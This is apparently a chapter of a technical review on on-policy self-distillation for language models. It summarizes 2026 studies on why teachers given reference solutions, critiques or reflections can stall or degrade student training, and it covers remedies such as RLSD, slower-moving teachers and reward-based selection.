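In SDPO, a model with feedback in its prompt teaches the same model without that feedback. A closely related method, *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), puts a worked solution in the teacher's prompt instead. In 2026, several research groups found that this kind of training can stall or make a model worse. Many of their experiments used solutions or successful attempts rather than critiques. The failures still matter for critiques because they arise when the teacher's predictions are turned into changes to the student's weights, and SDPO learns from critiques through that same step.

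### Teachers that miss the mistake

OPSD can correct a wrong answer only if the solution leads the teacher to assign less probability to the tokens where the student went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using wrong answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles and mathematics problems from Qwen3-1.7B and two Olmo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. An AI grader quoted the sentences where the reasoning went wrong, and a quote counted only if two AI judges accepted it.

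For the 20 tokens after the first mistake, the study measured how far the solution shifted the teacher's predictions and whether it made the student's own words more likely. It subtracted the shifts caused by a solution to a different problem, to exclude the effect of having any solution in the prompt. It compared the results with the same measurements after correct sentences in the same answer.

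The table gives the differences in standard deviations for the harder math problems. A useful teacher would have a positive shift at the mistake and negative support for the student's words there.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B: shift | Qwen3-1.7B: support | Olmo-3-32B: shift | Olmo-3-32B: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| The model's own critique | +0.18 | −0.07 | +0.40 | −0.42 |
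| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.78 | −0.54 | +1.20 | −0.62 |

Given the reference solution, the teachers hardly lowered the probability of the mistaken words, and the Qwen teacher even raised it. The main exception was the 32-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, where the solution reduced support for mistakes almost as much as GPT-5.2's critique (−0.41 and −0.43). For the Qwen answers, neither measure, averaged over the whole text, reliably separated correct answers from wrong ones to the same problem. In the convergence theory, a signal unrelated to the mistakes has an alignment ρ near zero there, so adding more of it gains almost nothing.

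Maniparambil and colleagues explain this by noting that locating a mistake requires comparing the answer with the solution step by step, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text never does. They therefore have a model write a critique that quotes up to five wrong passages, with a reason for each, and add it to the teacher's prompt. The critic works from the same reference solution, so it has no extra facts about the problem. However, GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model than the teachers, so the model's own critique is a fairer test of the explanation, and it helped much less.

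GPT-5.2's critiques located mistakes much more often than Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own answers. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real mistake in 57% to 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21%, and some of those matches were probably luck, since each critique could include up to five quotes. In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B listed five errors in a puzzle solution and then labeled all five quoted claims correct.

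They also separated the quotes from the reasons. Quotes mainly determined where the teacher reacted, and reasons determined whether it moved away from the mistake. When Qwen3-8B judged the smaller model's puzzle answers, GPT-5.2's full critiques reduced support for the mistakes by 0.79, but the quotes alone increased it by 0.21. A quote without a reason is like the remark in the coffee example that the temperature is off.

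In a small training experiment, Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters and tested it on puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding a teacher with critiques by GPT-5-mini raised this by 5.5 points, and adding a teacher with reference solutions raised it by 5.8. Adding both raised it to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote the critiques. The 5.8-point gain does not fit the paper's argument well, because it came from the kind of teacher that barely reacts to mistakes. Such a teacher may help elsewhere in the answer. The student's critiques worked better in training than their low accuracy would suggest, but every critic had the reference solution, so the student was not correcting itself unaided.

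### Feedback that needs interpreting

Unlike a reference solution, an error message is about the student's own attempt, but the teacher may still be unable to use it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used SDPO to train Qwen3-4B on Manufactoria, where the model writes programs in an unfamiliar language to check whether a tape of colored symbols contains a given pattern. Its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 1.0%. The model made only one attempt at a problem before each update, so the teacher had no successful attempts from the same group to use.

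Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation (RESD) adds a step in which the model writes a reflection on each failure's likely cause and the correction that would have avoided it. The model then adds general lessons to a "playbook". Later reflections record whether each lesson helped or misled the model, and RESD deletes lessons that did more harm than good. The teacher's prompt contains the reflection, the playbook and any earlier successful solution to the same problem.

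In one example, the program had to accept any tape containing the sequence BRBR. The first attempt referred to a state that did not exist. The second rejected GBRBR because it began with the wrong symbol, and the reflection on that failure was that the program should skip such symbols. The third attempt kept skipping after the tape ran out and entered an infinite loop. A further reflection limited the rule to tapes with symbols left, and the fourth attempt passed every test.

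RESD reached 35.8% on Manufactoria. The gains were smaller on a task that required programs to simulate bouncing objects, where RESD reached 4.3% and SDPO reached 1.0%. On FiNER, which involves labeling financial terms, RESD reached 53.7% and SDPO 40.9%. But SDPO reached 50.3% when it also trained on the model's own successful attempts, so most of the improvement on FiNER did not require reflections. The evidence for reflections is strongest on Manufactoria, where leaving them out lowered the share of test cases passed from 77.0% to 51.4%.

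These results seem to conflict with those of Hübotter and colleagues, whose model learned from error messages alone. That model trained on problems from ordinary programming contests, and it probably knew enough about such errors to connect a message to the responsible line. This kind of training assumes that the teacher can work out which tokens the feedback concerns, and that assumption fails on Manufactoria.

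### Habits that depend on the hidden text

The student can also learn habits that make sense only with the text hidden in the teacher's prompt, which Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call *leakage* in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. They used OPSD to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. In one answer, the trained model wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'", although its prompt contained no reference solution. Such remarks became more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

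Their explanation starts from a mismatch in information. Suppose a question has two equally common solutions. With one of them in its prompt, the teacher starts its answer with a certain word 90% of the time, and with the other, 10% of the time. The student can't know which solution the teacher has, so the best it can do is to use the word 50% of the time. The loss therefore never reaches zero. In general,

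OPSD loss = distance from the average teacher + I(next token; hidden text)

where the average is over possible hidden texts, and the mutual information I measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the hidden text. In this example I is about 0.37, and no amount of training can reduce it.

Training examples with the first solution raise the probability of the word, and those with the second lower it by the same amount. These changes average out to zero, but Yang and colleagues argue that they still accumulate. Early in training, the student is far from the average teacher, so the useful part of each update dominates. As that part shrinks, the changes from particular solutions dominate instead and teach the model to guess the hidden text from the question. Because the teacher shares the student's weights, it then makes more use of the hidden text, which makes the next changes larger.

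The formula is proven, but the accumulation and the feedback loop are only plausible, since averaging normally removes errors of this kind. The pushes wouldn't cancel, though, if each question were always paired with the same solution, as in many training sets. The remark about the reference solution has a simpler explanation. Every OPSD teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, so even the average teacher will sometimes mention one, and a student that matched the average teacher perfectly would do the same.

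This makes the habit a bias rather than noise. Like the critic who always asks for more detail, the teacher keeps pushing in the same direction even as the true slope shrinks, which creates the bias floor. The early peak and later decline in accuracy also fit this account.

Yang and colleagues reason that the direction of an update has to be reliable but can be sparse, whereas its size benefits from detail. In their method, RLSD, the pass/fail reward therefore decides whether the tokens of an answer become more or less likely, and the teacher affects only by how much. If A is the answer's GRPO advantage, each token gets

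A · clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)

where w is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's if A is positive, and the inverse if A is negative. The clip keeps w between 0.8 and 1.2, so the teacher can never change the sign.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the critique supplies the direction of an update. In the seventy-word answer about autumn leaves, the decision to start another sentence had an advantage of −0.25 under GRPO and −1.50 under SDPO. RLSD would set it to −0.30 and leave the correct word "chlorophyll" at −0.25. If every attempt failed, the advantage A would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from RLSD.

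The next table gives average accuracy in percent on five benchmarks of reasoning about images.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| OPSD | 52.5 |
| SDPO, with successful attempts as feedback | 52.7 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.9 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
| RLSD | 56.2 |

RLSD's teacher had only the correct final answer in its prompt, so this experiment did not test critiques. The published settings also let the teacher change each token's advantage by at most 10% at the start of training, and not at all after 50 of the 200 steps. It would be surprising if such a small adjustment produced a 2.3-point gain over GRPO, and part of that difference may be chance. GRPO's higher score than OPSD doesn't depend on this adjustment, and it supports the claim that reward is a safer source of direction than a teacher with hidden information.

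### Search agents that ignored the question

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, found a more complete collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia several times. The model made five attempts at each question. If one succeeded, it was added to the teacher's prompt as feedback for the others, so the feedback was a demonstration rather than a critique.

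The teacher was often clearly better than the student, but the student did not catch up, and its pass rate stayed near zero for much of training. The student had fallen into recurring templates of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question. Because the teacher needed a successful attempt, fewer successes also meant fewer useful updates.

One prompt shows why a strong teacher may have little to teach here. The question was whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark had won more Grand Slam titles. In the successful attempt, the model searched once, retrieved three passages about Stark and none about Leconte, and answered "Jonathan Stark", which the checker accepted. A teacher with this attempt in its prompt already has the evidence and the answer, while the student still has to learn what to search for. The convergence theory requires the teacher's predictions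 to point in a direction that improves the student's expected reward without the demonstration. They may not, because the teacher predicts better answers with the demonstration in view.

A more stable teacher helped. Freezing the teacher let the model recover from the collapse, and moving the teacher's weights 5% of the way toward the student's at each step worked even better. The final model averaged 0.206 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.114 before training and 0.348 for GRPO. Self-distillation ran for at most 200 steps, so longer training might have narrowed the gap with GRPO.

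A stronger teacher helped only partly. Training on the predictions of a separate 7-billion-parameter model, without demonstrations, reached a score of 0.274. When Yang and colleagues applied the same training to a model already improved by GRPO, its score fell from 0.348 to 0.287. Adding successful attempts to the larger teacher's prompt also made training less effective.

### What to put in the teacher's prompt

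Information that helps a teacher solve a problem may not make it a better teacher. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 725 competition problems. Given eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 76% unaided, 96% with the full solution in its prompt, and 99% with either a plan or a list of subproblems. Students trained with these three kinds of aided teacher solved 56%, 56% and 63% of AIME 2025 problems, respectively, compared with 66% before training. The largest drop is only about three problems, but none of the three teachers improved its student.

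Du and colleagues also found that the roughly 3% of tokens on which teacher and student disagreed most accounted for just over half of the total disagreement, so these tokens had a large effect on training. Strong disagreement is often a sign of leakage. When the researchers let the teacher continue writing from the points of strongest disagreement, 507 of the continuations referred to the teacher's private notes within 16 tokens, and only 64 contained a recognizable attempt at correction.

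The proposed remedy breaks each solution into steps and shows the teacher only the steps the student has already reached, plus the next ones. It also has the teacher write a few tokens wherever the two strongly disagree, then measures how surprising those tokens are to the student. The student learns little from predictable continuations, and very surprising ones usually depend on hidden information, so both get a low weight. In an audit of 15,043 continuations, 91% of the most surprising ones leaked hidden information.

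After three passes through the training data, the resulting model solved an average of 72.5% of problems from four competitions, with eight attempts per problem. GRPO reached 68.4%, and OPSD reached 65.9%, the same as the untrained model. The method uses no pass/fail reward in its updates, yet it outperformed GRPO, which depends on one, though by only about five problems out of 120. It still needs a verified solution to every training problem.

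In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review many such experiments on mathematical reasoning. They propose that extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it without being told. The table lists some of the results they collect, which come from different models and tasks.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 59.5, versus 63.0 with no extra information, when a strong model taught a weak one; no clear effect in self-distillation |
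| Full solution | Accuracy up to 17% lower (relative) in models that reason at length before answering |
| Step-by-step hints | 71.3, versus 63.0 with no extra information, when a strong model taught a weak one |
| Critique aligned with the errors | 5.3 points above a teacher with the full solution, 16.1 above GRPO |
| Rubric listing the criteria of a good answer | More varied answers, but little gain in accuracy |

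Kara and Ersoy's result on aligned critiques is the most relevant to directional feedback. In their experiment, a critic model copied the correct steps of an answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A teacher given this critique changed its predictions only at the errors, whereas a teacher given the full solution changed them throughout the answer, including where the student was right. The critique supplied the corrected steps as well as the location of the errors, so the result can't separate the effect of direction from that of added facts.

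Robert and Qader acknowledge that the literature only partly supports their ranking. Hints did well when a strong model taught a weak one, but in Du and colleagues' experiments, plans did no better than full solutions. No study has compared all these kinds of text under self-distillation with the same models and tests.

The review also shows that average accuracy can rise while a model solves fewer problems over repeated attempts. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, self-distillation raised the success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but had lost some rarer solutions. One cause is that a teacher given the answer does not express hesitation, so the student learns to write "wait" less often and reconsiders less. Critiques seem to have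 the opposite effect. In the puzzle answers that Maniparambil and colleagues studied, a critique made a word such as "Wait" or "But" the teacher's top choice for 24% of the tokens examined after mistakes, compared with 8% elsewhere. With the reference solution, the share was 5% in both places.

### Do steadier teachers and stronger models solve the problem?

The most common response to these failures is to make the teacher follow the student more slowly, but the best rate varies. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, compared frozen teachers with teachers that followed the student at four rates, in 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. Students learned more as the rate increased, up to a point that depended on the task and the model, and then learned less. This may explain why some earlier studies found moving teachers better than frozen ones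 and others found them worse. A developer would need some measure of performance to find the best rate.

Besides the rate, it mattered who wrote the answers that the students trained on. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had already learned, for example by requiring arithmetic in base 9. On these, students learned much more from answers that the teacher wrote than from the teacher's corrections to their own answers. Token-by-token correction seems to be a poor way to teach the right rule when a student's answers follow the wrong one from the start.

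Using stronger models is a more promising reply, at least for critiques. In the experiments of Maniparambil and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model marked mistakes more clearly with its own critiques than the smaller models did with theirs, while the reference solution was of little use at every size. The best current models are far more capable than any of these, so they would presumably write better critiques. But being better at solving problems does not automatically make a model a better teacher, and according to Robert and Qader, full solutions do the most harm to models that reason at length, which are usually the more capable ones. Better critiques can help when the teacher overlooks mistakes, but they do not solve the problem of advice that depends on information the student will never have.

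### The jobs left to scalar reward

Most of the successful systems still use scalar reward to decide which changes to keep. Prompt editors such as GEPA use it to choose among candidate prompts, and RLSD uses it to ensure that only answers that pass can become more likely. The evidence that selecting by reward matters is fairly good for prompts, where researchers have changed the selection rule alone. It is weaker for RLSD, which also differs from OPSD in giving its teacher less hidden information.

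Reward also selects the examples a model learns from. On programming problems, SDPO did much better when the teacher had successful solutions as well as error messages. When Zhang and colleagues removed stored solutions from RESD, the share of Manufactoria tests passed fell from 77.0% to 60.2%. These direct comparisons make this the best-supported of reward's roles. Selecting failures is useful too. Maniparambil and colleagues requested critiques only of answers that had already failed, and they told the critic in the prompt that the answer was wrong.

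The method of Du and colleagues calculates what fraction of the reference solution's steps the student has reached. It uses this fraction, rather than a pass/fail verdict, to order the problems and to decide how much of the solution the teacher may see. The fraction is a scalar score of the attempt, although the update never uses it as a reward.

Adding reward to the loss is not always enough to correct drift. Mixing GRPO into SDPO helped a weak model, but in the image experiments, adding OPSD's loss to GRPO's gave a lower average than GRPO alone. Training search agents on both losses also made them worse. When the losses are added, a biased teacher can outweigh the reward. RLSD avoids this by letting the reward alone determine the sign.

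Finally, developers can use scores to decide when to stop training. OPSD's accuracy on images peaked within 20 steps, and RESD's accuracy on the easier bouncing-object task began to fall after about 60. Zhang and colleagues recommend using RESD until successes are common and then switching to GRPO, which was more stable at that stage. The distillation loss is a poor guide to when to stop or switch. In the image experiments, it leveled off near its starting value while accuracy rose and then fell, and RESD often had a higher loss than the methods it outperformed. The loss measures only how far the student is from its teacher, so a developer watching only the loss could have missed the decline in accuracy.
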